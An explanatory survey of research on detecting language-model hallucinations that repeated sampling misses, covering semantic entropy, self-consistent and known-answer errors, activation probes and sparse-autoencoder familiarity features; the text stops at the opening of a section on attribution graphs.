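# Detecting the confident errors of language models that repeated sampling misses

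## Confident errors and why repeated sampling misses them

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature zero, which researchers call greedy generation, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer is fixed.

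Language models often state false things fluently, which researchers usually call hallucination. Because chance affects every answer, an easy way to catch some of these errors is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. When a model has no stable answer, its samples tend to disagree, and that disagreement is easy to measure.

A *confident error* is a wrong answer that a model gives with no expressed doubt and with either high probability or high agreement across samples. A model asked the same question ten times may give the same wrong answer every time, and a check for agreement will then pass it as correct. The *residue* is the set of confident errors that such a check doesn't flag.

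### Detecting errors by disagreement

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced a version of the check that needs only the model's text. Earlier fact-checkers needed either the model's output probabilities, which companies often withhold, or an outside database. SelfCheckGPT draws several more passages from the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original passage by how well the others support it. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists the ways of scoring that support: a similarity measure called BERTScore, automatic question answering, counts of word sequences, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, and a prompt that asks a language model whether a passage supports the sentence.

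Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues reduced the agreement among sampled answers to one number in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Semantic entropy treats meanings as the outcomes, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one.

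1. Draw several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale them so that the groups sum to one, and compute the entropy over the groups.

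In symbols, for a question *x* and meanings *c*:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

When the model's probabilities are hidden, a simpler version sets *P(c | x)* to the share of samples that fall in group *c*. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well, and it is easy to calculate by hand.

Take a scattered answer. The protein STARD10 transfers lipids. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B what it does, the model's answers included the regulation of a growth pathway, of the cell's skeleton, of genetic recombination and of lipid metabolism. Suppose that ten samples split four, three, two and one among those meanings. The entropy is

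$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28$$

The most that ten samples can score is ln 10, about 2.30, so 1.28 is a clear warning.

Concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but in an experiment by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered hydrogen gas with a probability of 0.98. If ten samples all carry that meaning, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −(1 × ln 1) = 0. Simhi and colleagues recorded an entropy of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from computer rounding.

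A correct answer that comes up ten times out of ten also scores zero. The calculation doesn't check answers against the world, so it can't distinguish a consistent error from a consistent correct answer. Drawing more samples gives limited help. If a model gives one wrong meaning with probability 0.98, all ten samples share that meaning about 82% of the time, and all fifty do about 36% of the time. Even when one sample in fifty has a different meaning, the entropy is only about 0.10. Correct answers can easily score higher than that by accident. In one case Farquhar and colleagues describe, the grouping step put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups, so a correct launch date was scored as uncertain.

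### The target of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". They use *confabulation* for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from errors that look similar but have other causes, including consistent mistakes learned from common misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, presents the method as a way to rule out careless errors with moderate confidence, using roughly ten times the computation of a plain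 answer.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats across samples, but this doesn't refute the method. Farquhar and colleagues also made an argument about how common such errors are. Their argument depends on a measure used throughout the field.

### Scoring a detector

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score errors lower than correct answers.

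Across thirty combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.790. A classifier trained on the model's final internal state averaged 0.687, even though such a classifier can in principle detect errors of any kind. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that arbitrary confabulations are a principal category of error. This may well be right for the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models they tested, but the evidence is indirect. The classifier could have scored lower because it was simple or had only 400 training questions per dataset, and the comparison did not count repeated errors.

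AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, but anyone who deploys a detector has to pick one. *Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate* is the share of errors a detector flags when it may flag only a set share of the correct answers. Suppose a model gives 800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, and its operator will tolerate false alarms on 5% (40) of the correct answers. With a recall of 30%, the detector flags 60 errors and misses 140. An agreement score has no useful threshold for errors that repeat ten times out of ten, because they tie at zero with every correct answer that also repeated ten times. Any threshold that flags these errors also flags all of those correct answers.

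### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave the repeated kind a formal definition. For a question, take the greedy answer *r*<sup>g</sup> and draw *k* further samples *r*₁ to *r*ₖ at a temperature above zero. The answer is a *self-consistent error* if it is wrong and

$$r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \cdots \equiv r_k \equiv r^{g}$$

where ≡ means "has the same meaning as". They used fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 and the same test of mutual implication as semantic entropy. Every other error counts as inconsistent.

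An error counts as self-consistent only if all fifteen samples agree, so one dissenting sample makes it inconsistent. An agreement check may still pass such an error. With ten samples, for example, a nine-to-one split has an entropy of only 0.33 nats. The set of errors that the check misses is therefore usually larger than the set of self-consistent errors. Its size depends on the check's threshold and on the sampling temperature, since lower temperatures produce more agreement across all questions.

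On the SciQ science questions, Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the inconsistent errors of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.46 on its self-consistent ones. Ties can produce a score below chance. If every error scores zero and one correct answer in ten scores above zero, the AUROC is 0.45, because the errors tie with most correct answers and score below the rest. Much of this result follows from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the errors for agreement and then tested a detector of disagreement on them. The informative findings are that such errors are common enough to study and that their number does not fall as models get larger.

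The two figures also show how much an overall score can hide. If all errors are compared with the same set of correct answers, the AUROC on a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts. A detector with an AUROC of 0.88 on four errors in five and 0.46 on the rest would therefore score 0.80 overall, about what Farquhar and colleagues reported on other models and datasets. A reader who saw only the 0.80 could not tell that the detector did no better than chance on a fifth of the errors.

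### Known answers and false beliefs

A model can repeat a wrong answer for quite different reasons. Simhi and colleagues first asked the question about hydrochloric acid plainly six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They kept only questions that a model got right all six times. They then asked again after a preamble in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project, and the answer changed from hydrogen chloride to hydrogen gas. This is a *known-answer error*, a wrong answer to a question that the same model answers correctly under another wording or prompt.

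Such errors can occur with ordinary prompts. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions that had passed the same six-answer test. The models answered roughly 3% to 14% of them incorrectly, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt, and some of the prompts only asked for accuracy. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 10% to 40% of known-answer errors had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

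These counts come from matching answers against a key, and keys can be wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues list as a certain error Gemma's answer "species richness" to a question about the measure of the number of different species in an area, because the key has "biodiversity". An ecologist would mark Gemma right. A manual check of forty errors for *HACK* found only one such case, so the problem is probably small, but correct answers marked wrong by a bad key are likely to be concentrated among the high-certainty examples.

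A *false-belief error* is a wrong answer that the model gives under every wording tried, with no sign that it holds the right one. "Belief" here means a stable disposition to give an answer. If a model's training text said many times that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and almost never corrected the claim, the model would repeat it to a child, an examiner or someone begging for accuracy. A different prompt would not help, because the model would have no better answer to give. Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*.

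Whether an error counts as persistent depends on how thoroughly the model has been tested. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in up to thirty paraphrases, under several instructions and sampling settings. One correct answer under any variation permanently removes an error from the persistent class, so the count of persistent errors is an upper limit. On trivia and short factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% of the errors were corrected by at least one variation and 36% by none. The remaining 2% involved expressed uncertainty.

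Kim and colleagues then added an instruction allowing the models to say "I don't know". The persistent group shrank from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the apparent false beliefs were therefore answers the models would withdraw in at least one condition. This rule is lenient, because a single admission of doubt among dozens of attempts counts as uncertainty. The test for a known answer is just as lenient. The typical question in the 62% group drew a correct answer on only 13% to 17% of its paraphrases, and some of those may be lucky guesses. Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers out of six, which is much stronger evidence that the model had the right answer.

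### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors *confabulations* and those that some rewording corrects *semantic illusions*. The earlier *Nature* paper, which also has Yarin Gal as an author, used "confabulation" for an answer that changes with the random seed. Other work from 2026, such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, keeps the older sense. A reader who applies a result about "confabulations" from one paper to another can end up with nearly the opposite claim.

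From here on, *arbitrary confabulation* has the meaning used in the *Nature* paper. Kim and colleagues' newer sense overlaps with it, because they require only that the answer stay wrong, even if the wrong answer changes. A model that named a different false function for STARD10 under every wording would be confabulating in both senses.

| Term | Test | Semantic entropy | Name in Kim and colleagues |
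|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary confabulation | The wrong answer changes with the random seed | High | Either name, depending on rewording |
| Self-consistent error | The same wrong meaning comes up in every sample | Zero | Either name, depending on rewording |
| Known-answer error | The same model answers correctly under another wording or prompt | High or low | Semantic illusion |
| False-belief error | The model is wrong under every wording tried, with no sign of the right answer | Usually low | Confabulation |

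### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes them more accurate, and it also seems to make their remaining errors more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one cannot show that reasoning causes this similarity, because the two differ in training data, size and much else. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) therefore used Qwen3, a family of open models that can run with or without a reasoning chain on the same weights (the numbers set by training). Althoubi drew eight answers to each problem in five benchmarks from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, changing only the reasoning mode.

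The outcome measure is the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are the same wrong answer. If *n* of the samples for problem *p* are wrong, and *n*ₐ of those give the particular wrong answer *a*, then

$$C(p) = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Eight wrong answers score 0 if they all differ and 1 if they are all identical. If five are identical, two others match each other and one matches none, the score is (20 + 2 + 0)/56, or about 0.39.

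The average index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes, five benchmarks). On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model, and the number of distinct answers across the benchmark fell from 522 to 339. The index also rose on multiple-choice tests, where the available answers are the same whether reasoning is on or off. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.650 to 0.771 for the 8B model.

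One objection is that a reasoning model gets the easy problems right, so its errors come from harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes produced at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and the other nine all showed a difference in the same direction. The case rests on this consistency because the individual estimates are rough. Four of the six original comparisons on open-ended mathematics have confidence intervals that include zero, and the ten results come from only two sets of weights.

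In practice, this does less harm than the index suggests, because reasoning also leaves fewer errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 0.369 to 0.136 on average. Taking the most common of eight answers improved accuracy about as much in either mode, once Althoubi adjusted for a more accurate model having less room to improve. However, agreement was somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones with reasoning on, at both model sizes. For the 8B model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks.

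## Probes trained on high-certainty hallucinations

An agreement check can't distinguish a repeated error from a repeated correct answer, but the model's computation may differ between the two. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate whether the model's answer is right.

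Simhi and colleagues argue that activations can reveal confident errors. In their experiments, probes continued to work well on these errors, while checks of the model's certainty did not. A probe did slightly better when they filled its training set with confident errors.

### Building a probe

1. Label some answers. Ask the model many questions and mark each answer right or wrong, usually against an answer key.
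2. Pick a layer and a token, and save the activations that the layer produces at that token for each answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this gives 4,096 numbers per answer.
3. Fit a classifier that separates the wrong answers from the right ones. The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each of the numbers a weight.
4. Set a threshold above which the probe flags an answer, using labelled answers that played no part in the fitting.

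With activations **h**, weights **w** and a constant *b*, the estimated probability of an error is

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the weighted sum is 2, the probe's estimated chance of an error, *p*, is 0.88. If the sum is −2, *p* is 0.12. Fitting finds the weights that minimize the total penalty over the training answers. The penalty for a wrong answer is −ln *p*, which is 0.13 when *p* is 0.88 and 2.13 when *p* is 0.12. The penalty for a right answer is −ln(1 − *p*).

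A probe uses activations the model already computes, so running it takes almost no compute compared with drawing ten extra answers. Most of the work is in labelling the training data, and the labels also determine what the probe can learn. If most of the labelled errors are ones the model was uncertain about, the probe may learn to detect uncertainty, and it will then miss the same confident errors as semantic entropy.

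Choosing a probe's layer and token is largely trial and error. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared choices on three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and three datasets. The best layer usually lay in the middle of the network, and they report having no principled way to find it. They also tried the answer's last token, the tokens of the exact answer, and an average over several selected tokens. They judge averaging the best overall, but their scores barely support this, since the mean AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset is 0.768 for both averaging and the last token. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens does much worse, at 0.685.

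### Early probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave models true and false statements on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and trained a small neural network on the resulting activations. On topics left out of training, the network labelled 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the statements were ready-made sentences rather than the model's own answers, so the result was only limited evidence that this method could catch a model's errors.

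In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models' own answers and found that information about correctness is concentrated in the tokens of the exact answer. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a large harbour city", for example, it is best to probe at "Sydney" rather than at the end of the sentence. In some cases, a model's activations encoded the right answer even though the model consistently generated a wrong one, which is encouraging for using probes to detect repeated errors. However, the probes generalised poorly from one dataset to another, and they concluded that models have no universal signal of truthfulness.

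### Collecting errors on known answers

Training a probe on confident errors requires examples of them. Simhi and colleagues collected such examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, which calls them CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". Their follow-up paper, *HACK*, calls them *certainty misalignment*. Both terms refer to errors that a model makes with high certainty, after a harmless change to the prompt, on questions it can otherwise answer correctly.

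A model counts as knowing the answer to a question if it answers correctly six times out of six. Few questions get mixed results. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, Llama-3.1-8B got 66% of questions right every time, 31% wrong every time, and 3% right only some of the time. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the split was 31%, 64% and 5%.

*HACK* changes the prompt mainly with seven everyday settings, including a plain request for help, the child's school project, and an instruction to be clear and factual, which has fifty paraphrases. Four annotators rated prompts of this kind as more neutral than prompts designed to break a model's safety training. Even instructions to be accurate could produce errors. Under one of them, Mistral-7B changed its answer about which ocean the Java Trench is in from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

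Not all of the changes are harmless, though. One setting, with deliberate typos, describes a student called Bob who is weaker than a classmate and only needs half marks to pass, which comes close to inviting mistakes. The knowledge check also includes three worked examples while the later prompts include only one, which may have changed some answers.

To test whether the right answers were available to the model, Simhi and colleagues tried *steering*, which means changing activations while the model answers. They took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added a multiple of it to 48 of the model's attention heads (components that carry information between tokens). On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of known-answer errors, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions that the models had failed all six times. The gap supports their way of sorting questions.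 Still, most known-answer errors stayed wrong, so a right answer stored in the weights isn't necessarily easy to recover.

### The certainty threshold

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. Each gives a continuous score, so they needed a rule for where "certain" begins. They took the threshold that best separates errors from correct answers. If *C* is the certainty score, *H* the set of errors and *F* the set of correct answers, the threshold is

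$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Big( \big|\{h \in H : C(h) > t\}\big| + \big|\{f \in F : t > C(f)\}\big| \Big)$$

Vertical bars denote the size of a set, so the sum counts certain errors plus uncertain correct answers. Suppose five errors have certainties of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95, and five correct answers have 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.65 has one error above it and one correct answer below it, so the sum is two, and no other threshold gives a lower sum. The error at 0.95 is a high-certainty hallucination, and the share is one in five.

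The certainty threshold depends on how many errors and correct answers are used to set it. Correct answers are far more common, so in their natural proportions they dominate the count, which lowers the threshold and makes more errors look certain. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of each to avoid inflating the number of errors classed as certain.

Across six models, two datasets and three measures, 9% to 43% of known-answer errors were above the certainty threshold. The range is wide because the measures disagree. For the base version of Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the share was 40% by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy. The entropy figure is closer to the share of errors that an agreement check would miss, although an answer can count as certain without all ten samples agreeing.

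These shares also assume that the operator accepts the false alarms produced by this threshold. In the example above, a check that flagged everything under 0.65 would flag one in five correct answers. Avoiding all false alarms would require lowering the threshold to 0.4, and the check would then miss three of the five errors. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms would probably see a larger share of missed errors than Simhi and colleagues report.

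Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to increase the certainty of errors. About a fifth of base Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The certainty of errors was about the same in Gemma-2-27B as in the smaller Gemma-2-9B.

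Simhi and colleagues found that high-certainty errors overlap across prompt settings more than randomly chosen errors do, which suggests that they are not just the tail of a noisy distribution. They compared the sets of errors from pairs of settings by Jaccard similarity, the number of items the two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. For base Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the similarity was 41% for errors with a high first-token probability and 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The pattern held for all six models. This consistency matters for probing because a classifier needs a stable category to learn.

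### CM-Score and the tuned probe

Simhi and colleagues then asked how well existing methods deal with these cases. Most of the methods they tested work by *abstention*: the system withholds an answer that looks unreliable. The CM-Score is the share of high-certainty errors that a method deals with successfully. If *M* is the set of errors it successfully mitigates and *C*<sub>d</sub> the set of high-certainty errors according to the certainty measure *d*, then

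$$\text{CM-}d = \frac{|M \cap C_d|}{|C_d|}$$

The strict combined version, CM, uses only errors that all three certainty measures mark as certain, while the flexible version, CM-F, uses errors that at least one measure marks as certain.

Abstaining on an answer amounts to flagging it, so for an abstention method the CM-Score is recall on the high-certainty errors. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors on questions whose answers it knows, 200 of them with high certainty. If a method abstains on 600 of these errors, including 40 of the high-certainty ones, its recall over all errors is 0.60 but its CM-Score is 0.20. The score doesn't fix the false-alarm rate, so a method that refused to answer anything would get a perfect 1. It therefore needs to be read alongside the share of correct answers that the method leaves alone, which Simhi and colleagues also report. For methods that reword the prompt,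 the score is an even looser measure of detection, because a mitigated error may be one that the model corrects.

They compared four kinds of method. The certainty methods used the variety among sampled answers and their average log-probability. The prompting methods added instructions such as a request to reflect on the answer. The ordinary probe was a logistic regression on the activations of the last token at the 15th layer. The fourth was their own *CM-tuned* probe, which has the same design but was trained on a set in which they repeated the high-certainty errors until these made up 65% of the examples. The training loss is a sum over examples, so repeating an example gives it more weight. If such errors were originally a fifth of the set, each would have to appear about seven times.

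Prompting scored lowest on the CM-Score. The certainty methods scored second lowest, doing well on errors in general but much worse on high-certainty ones. The ordinary probe had only a minor gap between the two kinds of error. The tuned probe scored highest, beating the existing methods by 1% to 5%, which Simhi and colleagues call a slight gain.

I'd put the weight of this result on the ordinary probe.

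The tuning adds at most 5%, while switching from certainty scores to activations removes most of the gap. But the comparison favours probes, because Simhi and colleagues selected the test cases for high certainty. Methods that rely on certainty were bound to do badly on these cases, and nothing in the selection worked against probes. When Tan and colleagues instead selected errors on which all samples agreed, probes did worse too.

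### Transfer between prompts

A probe is of little use if it only works on the prompt that produced its training data, so Simhi and colleagues trained probes under one prompt setting and tested them under the others. For each setting, they fitted a linear classifier to the activations of the final answer token, using up to 1,000 known-answer errors and 1,000 correct answers. Probes trained on other settings performed within 5% of probes trained on the target setting.

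This is good evidence that the probe doesn't just learn the wording of a preamble. It is weaker evidence about confident errors in particular, because the test covered all known-answer errors, not only the high-certainty ones. The settings also share one pool of questions, and the sets of errors from any two settings overlapped by 29% to 47%. Unless the split prevented the same question from appearing in both training and testing, some of the transfer may come from questions the probe was trained on.

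The test did not cover transfer between models, whose errors differ much more. Among questions that two models both answer correctly under a plain prompt, their sets of errors were only 9% to 16% similar. Simhi and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own training data.

The largest gap in the experiment's design is that the training and test sets include only errors where the model has the right answer but gives a wrong one, so they contain no false-belief errors. A probe could succeed on this data by detecting a conflict between the answer the model gives and the one it would normally give. A false belief involves no such conflict, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe would detect it.

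The excluded group is also much bigger. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B failed on all six attempts for 64% of questions. It passed the knowledge check on 31% and then got about 11% of those wrong under the everyday prompts, which is roughly 3% of all questions. Many failures in the excluded group will be arbitrary confabulations, which an agreement check can catch, but *HACK* doesn't report how many were confident.

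Prompts can also contain false information. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. Given these passages, the tested models answered mostly incorrectly on many questions that they had mostly answered correctly without a passage. The models' estimated uncertainty, which Zhou and colleagues calculated from the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities, tended to fall when it should have risen. Any system that feeds retrieved documents to a model could produce known-answer errors of this kind. But Zhou and colleagues report AUROCs for their probes only on questions without a passage, so it remains unclear whether a probe would flag an error copied from a misleading document.

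### Probes on long answers

All of these probes judge short answers to trivia questions. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token while a model writes several paragraphs. These probes target *entities*, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text.

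Obeso and colleagues based their labels on evidence from the web rather than an answer key. They gave models thousands of prompts that call for detailed answers, including biographies, legal cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each response, searched the web for evidence, and marked each entity as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information. The researchers treated the last two as hallucinations.

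If a model has learned a false date and repeats it every time, the search will still mark the date as wrong, so false-belief errors can enter the training data, which is an advantage over *HACK*. However, the labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with them on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

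A span such as "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits, and a probe that has to flag every token in it would learn from misleading examples. The training penalty therefore has two parts. If ℓ is the logistic-regression penalty described above, *p*<sub>i</sub> the probe's score for token *i*, and *y* is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, it is

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

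The left-hand sum runs over tokens and gives those inside an entity ten times the weight *w*<sub>i</sub> of the rest. The right-hand sum runs over entities and uses only the highest score in each. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe is trained on every token at first, but by the end the loss requires only one high score per false entity.

Obeso and colleagues placed the probe 95% of the way through the layers, which is the 30th of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained a stronger version with *LoRA* adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the model, trained together with the probe. The adapters change the model's output, but a penalty on such changes kept the effect small. The table gives the recall of each detector at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

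| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| LongFact (long answers) | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical, not in training) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| HealthBench (medical, not in training) | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
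| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| MATH (not in training) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| MATH (not in training) | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

These figures cover all errors, confident or not, but they can be used to calculate the minimum share of the errors missed by semantic entropy that the probe catches. On TriviaQA with the 70B model, the linear probe flagged 86% of errors and semantic entropy flagged 55%. Even if the probe caught every error that semantic entropy caught, the other 31 percentage points must come from the 45% that entropy missed, so the probe caught at least two thirds of the missed errors. Using both detectors, however, could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 20%. With the 8B model, the two detectors are almost level on TriviaQA, and the same calculation gives a minimum close to zero. The long-answer results need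 more caution because semantic entropy was designed for short answers and Obeso and colleagues had to adapt it.

Training data matters here as much as it does in *HACK*. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind on long ones, no matter how many examples they were trained on. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. A probe trained on trivia questions, like the CM-tuned one, would probably lose accuracy on a medical consultation.

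Probes transferred between models much better than the small overlap between models' errors in *HACK* would suggest. When one model's probe scored text written by another, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on the first model's own text. The two results may be compatible, since the errors Obeso and colleagues studied include many invented names and citations that no model would recognise, while the errors a model makes despite knowing the answer are specific to that model. The probes also scored well on MATH, which has no entities to check, so Obeso and colleagues suggested that the probes learn a broader signal of correctness. Critics argue that such probes mostly measure whether the model recalls something familiar.

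Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes ready for deployment. They tested them on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, by stopping Llama-3.3-70B and substituting "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Using the probe to cut errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Probes of this kind also have trouble with false relations between real things. If a model attributes a real judicial opinion to the wrong real judge, there may be no invented entity for the probe to flag.

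## Internal signals of knowing a fact versus guessing

A probe learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data, but researchers can't tell what that is from its weights. Others have looked for the signal itself. They hypothesize that a model computes differently when it recalls a fact than when it makes a plausible guess, even when the two answers sound equally sure.

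Training may partly explain why models sound as sure when they guess as when they know the answer. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, concentrates probability on whichever answer earns slightly more reward. In Qwen3-4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over seven tasks was 0.163, and further ordinary supervised training cut it to 0.034.

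Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, read the activations of Llama2-7B at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. From these, a small classifier predicted whether the answer would be a hallucination, with an average accuracy of 84% over 15 kinds of task. When they asked the model whether it could answer accurately, it nearly always answered yes. But the classifier did poorly on kinds of task it wasn't trained on. After training on translation, it was right about only 37.5% of question-answering queries. Because it scores only the question, it also can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, and it would probably miss a confident error on a question that looks easy.

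### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a more specific signal with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j a_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

Each **d**<sub>j</sub> is a *feature*, and *a*<sub>j</sub> measures how active it is. Most of the *a*<sub>j</sub> are zero for any one token, which makes it easier to work out what a feature responds to.

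They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They then read the features at the last token of each name and compared how often each feature was active on the two groups. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would have a separation score of 0.85. To find features that work for all four types, they picked the ones whose lowest score across the types was highest.

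The best "unknown" feature in the smaller model responded to "Michael Joordan", to the film "20 Angry Men" and to the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". A matching "known" feature responded to the real names. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown features were more active and the known features less so, as expected if they track familiarity.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the smaller model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations. Adding the unknown feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known feature reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. Removing the unknown direction from the model's weights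 cut refusals sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the mechanism involves attention heads that move facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names, and adding the unknown feature makes them attend less, even when the name is famous. The feature therefore seems to affect recall as well as refusal. But the researchers had to add it at about twice the usual size of the activations, so the experiments show what the feature can do more clearly than what it normally does.

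These features could catch a confident error about a subject that was rare in the model's training data. If a model outputs the same stereotyped birthplace for an obscure player in all ten samples, semantic entropy is zero, but the feature for unknown entities may still be active on the player's name. The features help much less when the name is common in the training data and only the requested fact is missing.

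Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts errors directly, measuring it just before the answer and excluding questions the model refused. The best one in the 2-billion-parameter chat model reached an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation". It probably reflects uncertainty, so its score on all errors is weak evidence of how well it detects confident ones.

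### Switching refusal off

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how familiarity and refusal interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses *attribution graphs*, which map how features raise or lower each other's activation and the likelihood of the next word.

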